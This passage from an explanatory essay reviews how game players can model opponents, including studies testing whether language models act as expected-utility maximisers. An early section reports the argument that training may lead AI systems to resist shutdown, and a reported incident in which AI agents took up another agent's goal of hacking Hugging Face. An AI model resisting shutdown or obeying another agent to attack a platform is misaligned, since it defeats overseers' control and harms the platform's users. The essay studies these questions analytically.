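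In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) warned more generally that the rational agents of game theory may not be a good model of highly capable AI systems. An opaque system produced by evolutionary training, for example, might run on a "complex network of decision-making heuristics not easily captured in a utility function". The system that insists when its opponent hesitates would be a simple case. One could write down a utility function for it, but the function would only list its habits.

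### Why optimisation may still favour goals

Habits do worse when training is more varied. Suppose the training opponents' values of q are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the system can estimate each opponent's q from earlier rounds. Always yielding and always insisting each earn 1.5 on average, while insisting only when q is above 1/2 earns 1.75. Training then rewards the policy an expected utility maximiser would follow.

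In any rounds where each side would lose 2 if talks failed, the system also has to change its threshold to 3/4. Keeping it at 1/2 would earn 1.5 in those rounds, compared with 1.625 for the correct threshold. The gain is 0.125, half as much as before, and it comes only in the rounds with the larger loss. So training still pushes towards maximisation, but more weakly as the policy gets closer to it.

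If a system faces enough different payoffs, a separate habit for each becomes hard to learn and store. A system that estimates the consequences of each action and compares them can handle all the payoffs, including combinations it has never encountered. This is probably the best reason to expect strong optimisation to produce systems that pursue goals. Maier and colleagues note that deep learning's tendency to find simple solutions can lead to internal models of the world, and to neural networks that perform a kind of optimisation while they run.

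They think a system can still have goals when the Objective Satisfaction Assumption fails, because strong optimisation favours behaviour that helps with many different tasks, such as staying in operation and gaining new abilities. A system that prevents people from switching it off can finish more of its tasks, so training may favour resisting shutdown even if the developers never wanted it. The system would then pursue goals its developers didn't intend.

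Thorstad doubts that this follows so easily. A system may have several goals, and staying in operation can help with one while conflicting with another, such as respecting what people want. Predicting that a system will resist shutdown requires knowing all its goals and how much weight each has.

A system can also pursue goals without maximising expected utility. The purchasing system pursued low prices and fast delivery despite the gaps in its preferences. A system can also be limited in how it pursues a goal. A chess program may play better than any human and never try to persuade its opponent to resign, because it considers only legal moves. Many developers will want such limits, since a system that pursues its goal by every available means can do a lot of damage.

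Goals can also come from sources other than the reward. Levine cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them this goal. The same trained model may pursue different goals depending on the messages it receives.

Thorstad's dog behaves a little like this. It picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. On his account, the dog prefers eating the thing to leaving it, but has a different preference on condition that he asks it to let go. An observer who had only seen the dog eat would predict the wrong action after the request. Similarly, a negotiating agent may insist or yield depending on the goal its client gave it. A player estimating q may then learn more from the client's instructions than from the reward the developers used in training.

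## How closely tested AI systems follow expected utility

A negotiating agent that insists for one client and yields for another could still maximise expected utility, if each client's instructions set its utility function. To test whether trained systems maximise expected utility, researchers have fitted utility functions to language models' choices, studied the models' play in games and compared their beliefs with Bayes' rule. A good fit to the choices used in the fitting is weak evidence, because some utility function fits almost any behaviour. The evidence is stronger if the function predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fit, and stronger still if it predicts another kind of behaviour.

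### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to compare pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each model had to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers.

They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome *x* as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

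P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

Larger models were more consistent. In the largest ones, all from early 2025 or before, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. The fitted utilities also predicted test comparisons more accurately in larger models. Earlier work, including the 2024 benchmark STEER, had found rational choices mainly in small, constrained tasks.

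To follow expected utility, a model must rank outcomes consistently and also assign a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, a utility equal to the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues measured the gap between a lottery's utility and this average, and found that it shrank as models became more capable.

Other tests have been less favourable. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study that found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though fewer when models reasoned more before answering. It can be hard to tell which axiom has failed. As *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out, Allais's pattern of choices may violate independence, or it may arise because the chooser cannot compare some of the options.

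Researchers can't tell from forced choices alone whether a model's preferences are complete. A model with no preference between A and B must still pick one, so a preferential gap can look like indifference unless researchers also test whether slightly improving one option makes the model prefer it.

### Order and wording

Pooling the two orders can hide the effect of order on a model's choices. Suppose a model always chooses *x* when *x* comes first, but only 40% of the time when *x* comes second. The pooled figure of 70% looks like a moderate preference for *x*, but someone who knows the order can predict the model's choices better.

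*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that some language models favored the option listed first in a game where one side wants the two moves to match and the other wants them to differ. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose whichever letter the prompt listed first 67% of the time, and GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 61% of the time. Their choices looked balanced when counted by letter instead of position, with shares between 48% and 53%. Reasoning before answering reduced the share of first-listed choices from 78% to 66% in Gemma 4 31B, but raised it from 50% to 82% in Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

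This bias alone does not refute expected utility, since a player who thinks both moves are equally good may break the tie in any way. But if the winner of each round gains 1 and the loser loses 1, an opponent who knows about a 67% bias and the order of the letters can win an average of 0.34 per round.

Wording can have larger effects. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models chose option B in 4.3% of responses to one prompt and 68.8% of responses to a logically equivalent one. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Changes in the prompt shifted their answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. Such shifts can be consistent with expected utility if the rewording changes how the system interprets the question. That explanation is plausible when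 a prompt that asks for advice triggers a refusal, but not when only the order of the options changes.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models assign stable values on behalf of a person whose preferences the prompt describes. Suppose a model says this person would pay up to $300 for flight X and $400 for flight Y. If X costs $200 and Y costs $250, Y is the better offer by $50. The model should then answer $50 when asked directly how much Y's price would have to rise to make the offers equally good.

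The six models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, often gave answers that did not agree in this way. Ford and colleagues put each question to each model 15 times and averaged the answers, so random variation alone does not explain the disagreements. Even with the best-fitting values, typical errors were 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers from the two ways of asking clearly favoured different offers.

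A single utility function therefore failed to fit even the averages of answers already seen. The test assumes that each extra dollar paid reduces utility by the same amount. Ford and colleagues also note that people are inconsistent about prices, and they did not test whether the models are more inconsistent than people.

### One ranking or several?

Random errors around a single ranking might explain cycles in a model's choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this explanation on seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, city populations, isotope half-lives, and people whom a runaway car might kill.

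Suppose a model chooses *x* over *y* 70% of the time and *y* over *z* 80% of the time. If the model has one ranking and the same kind of random error on every item, it must choose *x* over *z* at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found significant violations of this rule for every model and task, even with the prompt and the order of options fixed.

The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used can break the rule, because its errors may be larger for some outcomes than for others. But it can't produce a cycle of majority choices, and GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed one. When choosing whom to sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

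Chawla and colleagues propose that an AI model's answers combine several rankings, each free of cycles, much as a vote among three directors combines theirs. Their statistical model draws one ranking for each answer and chooses by it, with some random error. In most cases it predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, and it did best on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

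A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. When ranking 50 cities by population, for example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which is a confusion about facts. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas, but about three for jokes.

A player could treat the rankings as types in Harsanyi's sense and infer from early moves which ranking an opponent is using. This would help only if the opponent kept the same ranking throughout a conversation, but in the statistical model, the opponent draws a new one for every answer.

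### Do the utilities predict other behaviour?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore often predicted new answers, though these were still answers about what the model would choose.

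Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences. The models also tended to agree with each other. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for question types and about 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks from different industries. So a player who has seen one language model choose may be able to guess roughly what another will prefer. Several models again showed large position biases, which the researchers removed statistically before ranking the tasks.

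A preference may affect what a model chooses without affecting how hard it tries. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was one the model had ranked either high or low.

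Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work. When told directly to make an effort, they produced the preferred text 76.8% of the time.

One explanation is that the models did not believe the sponsor's promises, in which case a maximiser would have no reason to work for them. But when the promised outcome was harmful, the judges preferred the resulting text to one written with no promised outcome only 40.5% of the time, so the models did respond to some promises. Training to avoid harm may explain that response without any general link between utility and effort.

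### Preferences in games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, inferred models' preferences from how they played games. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games in which a player's own gain can conflict with the other player's or with the environment. In one game, each player decides how many of ten tokens to contribute to a common good. The prompt stated the partner's rule, so the models did not have to infer it.

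Apart from a constant factor, the utility function was

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − e|X − Y| + vE.

X is the player's own money, Y the partner's, and E the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *e* and *v* measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of concern for money that goes to the partner.

Such preferences can reverse the best response. Suppose an opponent in the insist-or-yield game has m = e = 0.5 and cares about neither the environment nor the player's money in itself. Its utilities are then:

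| | Player insists | Player yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent insists** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Opponent yields** | −0.5 | 1 |

This opponent does best to yield if it thinks the player will yield with probability above 1/2, and to insist if that probability is below 1/2. An opponent that cares only about its own payoff does the opposite.

Abels and colleagues also allowed for departures from maximisation. An AI system might choose a slightly worse action, discount the future, plan only one round ahead, repeat its last action or act at random. Models that included these departures predicted held-out choices better than models that assumed optimal planning. A model fitted in one game also kept some predictive value in the others, but preferences inferred from 15 separate choice tests, ten established and five new, did not consistently predict play.

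The researchers also gave the models 24 personas, such as one that cared only about its own payoff. The inferred weights broadly followed these instructions, with exceptions that varied by model and game. The fitted preferences therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, so a player would have to estimate them again if a client changed the instructions.

### Best replies to what belief?

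*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but poorly in games that require coordination. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), later models did at least as well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as the best of 240 classical strategies. However, a high score does not show that a player's moves are best replies to any belief. One of the 240 strategies, *tit-for-tat*, applies the copying opponent's rule to the prisoner's dilemma without having any beliefs.

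*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) compares a language model's moves with what its written reasoning indicates about its opponent. In most games, an accurate belief made the best action more likely. But in almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, the model ended up with the wrong belief. As rounds of mutual defection accumulated, it increasingly believed that its opponent always defected. It then kept defecting, although cooperating would have been better against tit-for-tat.

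Much of this play may be subjectively rational, because defecting is the best reply to an opponent that always defects. But the belief that the opponent always defects is harder to defend. After a round of mutual defection, a tit-for-tat player and a constant defector are both certain to defect again, so by Bayes' rule another defection doesn't change their relative odds. And an opponent that cooperated in the first round, as tit-for-tat does, can't be one that always defects.

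*Beyond Successful Play* separates forming a belief from acting on it. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7% of the decisions examined when it had to form its own beliefs about an opponent, and in 96.3% when the researchers supplied the correct probability of the opponent's next move. Most of its mistakes therefore came from poor predictions, and an expected-utility model describes its choices well when the prompt includes the right belief. A player facing GPT-5.4 still has to predict what it will believe when no one supplies that probability.

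*Revealed Rationality* cites a 2026 finding that language models fail to apply Bayes' rule correctly but do much better after training on a Bayesian model's predictions. For the soft and hard opponents, which yield with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, such training would teach a model to predict a 0.68 chance that the opponent yields again after yielding once. Training on the opponent's actual next move would be less informative, since it shows only what happened once. But learning to predict correctly in one kind of problem does not guarantee correct predictions about an opponent that copies or adapts, unless the Bayesian model also included such opponents.

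### Using ability towards a goal

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a given goal. It tests models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks that combine several abilities, and finds that most of them are not fully goal-directed.

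Suppose a negotiating system estimates *q* well enough in 90% of tests and, given *q*, chooses the right action in 90%. If the errors are independent, it should do both correctly about 81% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time when told to earn as much as it can, it is not fully using its abilities. An expected-utility model that assumed full effort would overestimate how well this system plays. This conclusion holds only if the tests cover every ability the task needs, because an untested weakness would look like a lack of effort.

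Irrelevant features of a task can also distract a system from its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent coped with changes to its environment that didn't affect the difficulty, but was influenced by cues that merely resembled a goal. The first result supports using the agent's goal to predict its behaviour in new environments, but the second means that an observer must also know which distractions are present.

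### Exploiting strong systems

According to the argument from exploitation, highly capable systems should leave nothing for an opponent to exploit. *Revealed Rationality* cites studies in which researchers did exploit language models, using combinations of bets that guaranteed the models a loss and series of trades that extracted value from them.

Go provides a harder test, because the goal is clear and the programs play better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs. These opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, though they did not play Go well by ordinary standards. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer's help. It also worked against other superhuman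 programs that the opponents had not trained against.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training a Go program on hand-constructed positions that resembled the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of its neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one.

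These losses show that Go programs of that period could be very strong on average and still be exploitable. They do not show that the programs had circular preferences, because a program whose only goal is to win can still misestimate which moves lead to a win. Someone who modelled KataGo as a player that makes good moves would have correctly predicted most of its games but almost none of its games against these attackers.

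### The case for and against an expected-utility model

A player needs only a model that predicts the opponent well enough to choose a reply, even if the opponent violates some of the axioms. On the most favourable reading, the experiments show that utilities with some allowance for error can do this. They predict held-out choices and carry some information from one game to another. A player can often find out the prompt, the persona and the order of the options, and include them in the model. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that consistency improves with capability. If that continues, the approximation should get better.

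The most serious objection is that these tests may measure only how consistently a model answers questions. A language model could learn from its training text which of two outcomes people usually call better, and answer consistently, without that ranking guiding anything else it does. That would explain Zhou and Ackerman's results. Greater consistency in larger models would then be weak evidence about how they will negotiate.

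Adding the prompt and the order of options to the model also has a drawback. If every new wording requires new utilities, the observer must see the opponent's choices under that wording before predicting them, and the utility function does little more than record those choices. Abels and colleagues successfully carried preferences from one game to another, which is the best evidence that new utilities are not always needed. But an improvement over optimal planning shows only that allowing for errors helps, not that a model without a utility function would have predicted the same moves less well.

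## Opponent models without the assumption of expected utility

Bayes' rule places no condition on how an opponent decides. To update its credence in a hypothesis, a player only needs the probability of each observed move under that hypothesis. "The opponent copies the player's last move" gives these probabilities just as well as "the opponent maximises expected utility". A player that maximises expected utility therefore need not attribute beliefs or preferences to its opponent.

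*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents *Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination* (HBA), an algorithm that combines Harsanyi's types with Richard Bellman's method of planning several steps ahead. "Ad hoc" means the player has no agreement with the others and does not know beforehand how they will behave.

### Candidate policies as types

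The designer of an HBA player gives it a list of types. Each type is a complete policy, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compare to a program that governs the opponent's behaviour. A type may learn, retaliate or reason about the player.

The player first works out its credence in each type θ from the history H of past moves:

P(θ | H) ∝ P(θ) × Π π_θ(b_t | H_t)

Here P(θ) is the prior, and π_θ(b_t | H_t) is the probability that type θ would have made the opponent's move b_t after the history H_t. The player then chooses the action with the highest value of

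E(a | H) = Σ P(θ | H) Σ π_θ(b | H) · [u(a, b) + δ · max E(a′ | H, a, b)].

The first sum runs over the types and the second over the opponent's possible moves *b*. The bracket contains the payoff in this round and the discounted value of playing as well as possible afterwards. This formula is for one opponent in a repeated game, and the general version also covers several opponents and a changing environment. Without the discounted value, the formula would be Harsanyi's expected utility with the posterior in place of the common prior. It does not require the opponent to play a best response.

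In the 2015 paper, the credences stay fixed while the player looks ahead. Albrecht and colleagues later updated them along each imagined course of play, so an action can gain value from what it would reveal about the opponent. The computation needed to look ahead grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

### Six moves of the copying opponent

The player who faced the copying opponent considered only two hypotheses, that the opponent yields with probability 0.9 and that it yields with probability 0.1. In the first six rounds the opponent yielded twice, insisted three times and then yielded again. We can add a third hypothesis, that the opponent yields in the first round with probability 1/2 and afterwards copies the player's last move with probability 0.95.

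| Type | Prior | Probability of the six moves | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields with probability 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.0007 | 0.04 |
| Yields with probability 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.0007 | 0.04 |
| Copies | 0.02 | 0.387 | 0.92 |

The third figure for the copying type is 0.5 × 0.95⁵. The calculation takes both players' moves as given, although a player that had considered copying from the start might have moved differently.

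The copying type only approximates the real opponent, who always yields first and never makes a mistake. The approximation does not have to be very close. If the type copied with probability 0.7 instead of 0.95, its posterior would still be 0.70.

A simple expected-utility type fits the six moves much worse. Suppose it maximises the payoffs in the table, expects the player to yield as often as before (with the count for each action starting at 1), chooses at random in a tie and otherwise does the opposite of what it intends with probability 0.05. The six moves then have a probability of about 1 in 34,000 under this type, compared with 1 in 1,370 under either fixed type. A maximiser that expected retaliation could match the copying type, but only because copying would be built into its beliefs.

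The new type also changes what the player should do. The player now assigns probability 0.91 to the opponent yielding in round 7. If the game ended there, the player should insist, because insisting is worth 2.74 and yielding is worth 1.91. With two rounds left and no discounting, the player should yield first, because yielding and then insisting is worth 4.65, while insisting and then yielding is worth 3.82.

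### Opponents that change their behaviour

Multiplying probabilities has the drawback that a type is ruled out permanently if it gives a single observed move a probability of zero. Suppose the player considers only two types, one that always yields and one that always insists, but the opponent switches at random between the two behaviours. Once the opponent has both yielded and insisted, the player has ruled out both types and can no longer predict the next move.

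Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore also tried adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them, with more weight on recent moves. The player can then return to a type it had almost given up. But a sum can lead to the wrong credences. If the opponent always yields, and the player's list contains only that type and one that tosses a fair coin, an unweighted sum leads to credences of 2/3 and 1/3, however long the player watches. Multiplying the probabilities would correctly rule out the coin.

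### Foraging robots and exhibition visitors

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA in a simulated foraging task in which players move around a grid and collect items of food. Each player and item has a level, and players can pick up an item only if they stand next to it and their levels add up to at least the item's. So they often need each other's help, but they cannot agree on a plan.

In the largest test, HBA controlled one of three players on a 10 × 10 grid with eight items. The other two followed simple rules, such as going to the nearest visible item, or used one of two learning algorithms. Some changed their behaviour at random during the game. HBA's list of types contained only four simple rules, all for players that could see the whole grid. The real players saw only part of it, so none of the types was exactly right.

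Over 1,000 games, HBA earned more than twice as much per time step in completed games as the three learning algorithms that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compared it with. The version that gives more weight to recent moves earned more than three times as much. HBA completed about 83% of the games, compared with 73% to 75% for the others. Six people who played the same games completed all of them, and the best player also earned more per step than a version of HBA that was given the other players' types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this partly to people's greater ability to plan.

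The other experiment took place at a public science exhibition in London in 2012. Visitors played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against a learning algorithm that counts past moves, without knowing which was which. Of the 427 participants, 186 chose the repeated prisoner's dilemma and 241 chose rock-paper-scissors. HBA had five types for the prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat, and six for rock-paper-scissors.

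HBA's average payoff did not differ significantly from the counting algorithm's in either game. But in over 28% of its prisoner's dilemma matches, both sides cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the counting algorithm. HBA could predict how its own moves would affect a visitor who retaliated or returned favours. In rock-paper-scissors its winning rate was 53.7%, compared with 44.0% for the counting algorithm, probably because it detected changes in behaviour sooner.

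These results show that a short list of rules can be useful against people, whose real policies are surely more complicated. The results are weaker evidence about how people decide. Albrecht (2015) cautions in *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems* that the experiment did not always follow the established protocols of behavioural economics. The visitors were also young, about 17 on average. Neither experiment compared HBA with a player that modelled the others as maximisers.

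### When wrong types are good enough

Albrecht and colleagues ask when a player can still complete a task despite having wrong types for its opponent. In their example, the player must choose the same action as an opponent that alternates between left and right, starting with left. The player considers two types: one always goes right, and the other repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict that the opponent's second move is right, so the player succeeds by then.

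Now suppose that the player's only hypothesis is that the opponent alternates, starting with right. The player predicts the wrong action every time, so it always makes the wrong choice and expects to succeed on the next attempt. Albrecht and colleagues call a list of types *critical* if it can trap the player in such a cycle. One remedy is to add a type that learns from the opponent's moves. As its predictions improve, the player's credence in it rises, and eventually the player takes the correct action.

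For lists that are not critical, they compare the player with an ideal one that always knows the true types, and prove three guarantees:

- If the ideal player has some chance of completing the task, so does the real one, provided that it takes only actions that could in fact lead to completion.
- If the ideal player is certain to complete the task, so is the real one, provided that it only enters situations the ideal player might enter.
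- If the player cares only about finishing and not about how soon, it has the same chance as the ideal player, provided that it takes only actions the ideal player might take.

Under the strongest guarantee, the player is also as likely as the ideal player to finish within any given time. This guarantee holds if the two courses of play can be matched situation by situation, with the same probabilities of moving from one group of equivalent situations to another. The player's beliefs can be wrong as long as these probabilities stay the same.

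A designer can check this condition with existing software methods, but the ideal player in the comparison knows the true types, so the check works only for opponents that the designer can describe. The guarantees also concern tasks that are either finished or not. They do not show how much a player would earn in the insist-or-yield game.

In experiments with many small games, Albrecht and colleagues found that a prior favouring opponent types the player could do well against often led to higher payoffs than a uniform prior, even though the prior did not affect which opponent the player met. Their explanation is that optimistic first moves can steer play in a good direction, and that the player soon learns if its optimism was wrong.

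### Intentional and subintentional models

A player can treat some opponents as maximisers and others as non-maximisers. In 2005 Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced *interactive partially observable Markov decision processes*, or interactive POMDPs, a framework for players that receive only noisy information about their situation. Each player assigns probabilities to states of the environment and to models of the other players.

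An *intentional* model attributes beliefs and a utility function to the opponent and predicts that it will act optimally given them. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance. The opponent's beliefs may include models of the player, which may include models of the opponent, so in practice the nesting has to stop at some level. A *subintentional* model predicts moves from past observations without attributing beliefs or utilities. Examples are a coin with a fixed bias, a table of frequencies, and a machine with a few internal states. The copying rule needs only two states, one for each move it might have to repeat.

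Subintentional models can be hard to learn. Albrecht and Stone note that finding a machine of this kind that fits an opponent's behaviour is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Interactive POMDPs are harder still, because the player must also track what everyone may have observed. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy considered them infeasible to solve for most problems. HBA avoids part of the difficulty by assuming that every player sees all the moves.

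Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, distinguish the best strategy given a person's beliefs from what that person will probably do. In their example, Alice, a baseball manager, must decide whether to tell a runner to steal a base. Experts have advised her to do so, and she can blame them if she follows their advice and it fails. Bob, the other manager, assigns a probability of 0.7 to her following the experts and 0.3 to her choosing the best response to her beliefs about him. He can then plan for both possibilities. A program built this way did better than the top entrants to a competition for rock-paper-scissors programs.

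### Quantal response

A *quantal response* model treats the opponent as Boltzmann-rational: it makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. With λ in place of β, the formula is

P(a) = exp(λ · EU(a)) / Σ exp(λ · EU(a′))

Here EU(a) depends on what the opponent believes about the player. If λ is 0, the opponent chooses at random. As λ grows, its behaviour approaches that of a maximiser.

In a *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, each player's beliefs about the others' error-prone behaviour are correct. Take the version of the insist-or-yield game in which each side loses 2 if talks fail. If the other side yields with probability q, insisting is worth 4q − 3 more than yielding. In an equilibrium where both sides follow the same policy,

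q = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(4q − 3))).

With λ = 1, the solution is q ≈ 0.62. In the corresponding Nash equilibrium, q is 3/4 and the player is indifferent between its actions. Against opponents that yield only 62% of the time, the player should yield, because its expected payoff is then 1.62 instead of 1.12.

### Level-k reasoning

A *level-k* model keeps maximisation but drops the requirement that beliefs be correct. A level-0 opponent follows some simple rule, such as choosing at random. An opponent at any higher level k chooses the best response to level k − 1:

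a_k = the action with the highest EU against a level-(k − 1) player.

In the same version of the game, a level-0 opponent yields with probability 1/2. That is below the threshold of 3/4, so a level-1 opponent yields. A level-2 opponent expects this and insists, a level-3 opponent yields, and so on. If the player gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to levels 0, 1 and 2, then

q = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6,

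and the player should yield.

The model became popular through guessing games. In an experiment that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, people chose numbers from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. If level-0 players average 50, level 1 guesses about 33 and level 2 about 22. Many first guesses were near these two numbers, although everyone guesses 0 in the Nash equilibrium. The model's weak point is that its predictions depend on how level-0 players are assumed to behave. In the insist-or-yield game, assuming that level-0 opponents always insist would change every prediction for the higher levels.

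### No-regret learning

An opponent that is still learning may have no stable beliefs at all. Its *regret* is the average amount by which the best single action, taken in every round, would have beaten what it actually did:

R = max (1/T) Σ [u(a, s_t) − u(b_t, s_t)]

The maximum is over the opponent's actions *a*, *b_t* is its actual move in round *t*, and *s_t* is the player's move. A *no-regret* learner has regret that falls to zero or below as the number of rounds *T* grows. Several simple algorithms achieve this by shifting towards actions that would have done well, without modelling the other player.

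In 2015 Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos used this assumption to infer what advertisers are willing to pay for a click. Econometricians had usually assumed that bidders were in equilibrium, which is doubtful in an online auction where conditions keep changing. Suppose instead that a bidder's average regret is at most ε. If a click is worth *v* to the bidder, then for every fixed bid b′

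v · ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε,

where ΔP(b′) is the average number of extra clicks that always bidding b′ would have brought, and ΔC(b′) is the average extra cost. The data give ΔP and ΔC, so the inequalities determine which pairs of *v* and ε are possible. The method yields a set of possible values instead of a single one. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos applied it to auctions on Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

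The same method works on the six moves of the copying opponent. Let *x* be what the opponent gets when it insists and the player yields, and suppose that the other payoffs are those in the original table. The opponent earned 5 + x in total. Given the player's moves, always insisting would have earned 3x, and always yielding 9. An average regret of at most ε therefore requires

3x ≤ 5 + x + 6ε and 9 ≤ 5 + x + 6ε.

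So *x* must lie between 4 − 6ε and 2.5 + 3ε. No value fits if ε is below 1/6, and at 1/6 the only value is 3, which is the true payoff. If ε is 0.2, *x* can be anything from 2.8 to 3.1.

This success is a coincidence. Against a player who always yields, the copying opponent earns 2 per round, while always insisting would earn *x*, so the method would give *x* an upper bound of 2 + ε. With *x* = 3, the opponent's regret would be 1 in every round, and a no-regret learner would have started to insist. The regret calculation also holds the player's moves fixed, so it leaves out any retaliation that insisting would have provoked.

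### Protection against a wrong model

Even a long list of models may omit the real opponent, so the player may want to limit how much it can lose by trusting the list.

The economist Jörn Rothe considers players who know how a rational opponent would act but have no idea what a non-rational one would do. He represents this with *non-additive beliefs*, in which the weights given to an event and its opposite may sum to less than 1. In a simple version, the player gives a weight *c* to the opponent's being rational and assumes the worst for the rest:

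V(a) = c · EU(a | rational opponent) + (1 − c) · min u(a, b)

Suppose a rational opponent would yield with probability 0.75 in the original game. Insisting is then worth 2.25c and yielding is worth 1.75c + (1 − c), so the player should insist only if c is above 2/3. An ordinary Bayesian with c = 0.6 who expected non-rational opponents to yield half of the time would insist, because insisting would be worth 1.95 and yielding 1.65. Rothe's player would yield at the same c. Its caution lowers its expected payoff, as a maxmin player's does, but it is cautious only about the part of its belief that the model does not cover.

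Designers of game-playing programs face a similar choice. Albrecht and Stone write that early programs usually planned for a flawless opponent, until researchers recognised that exploiting real players' limitations could bring better results. But exploiting an opponent's weakness usually makes the program exploitable too.

The *restricted Nash response*, which Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling developed for poker in 2007, lets the player choose how much to risk. The player assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability *p* and is otherwise free to play as damagingly as possible. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the player chooses the policy σ that maximises

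p · u(σ, model) + (1 − p) · min u(σ, τ),

where the minimum is over all the opponent's policies τ.

In a simple coin game, the player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the model opponent shows heads 70% of the time, always showing heads earns an average of 0.4 per round against the model but loses 1 per round against an opponent that has noticed. The player should switch from tossing its coin to always showing heads only if 0.4*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the opponent follows the model. This requires *p* to be above about 0.71. Poker involves many decisions, so the player's policy changes more gradually as *p* rises, and Johanson and colleagues found policies that exploited the model well at little extra risk.

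Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied a stricter standard, *safe exploitation*. Over a whole match, the player must expect to earn at least as much as equilibrium play guarantees. The player may therefore risk only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes, not winnings that came from luck. This rules out exploitation entirely in the coin game, because tossing a fair coin earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does, so the opponent never gives anything away. In poker, by contrast, an opponent who folds an unbeatable hand gives something away.

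### Learning from hidden moves

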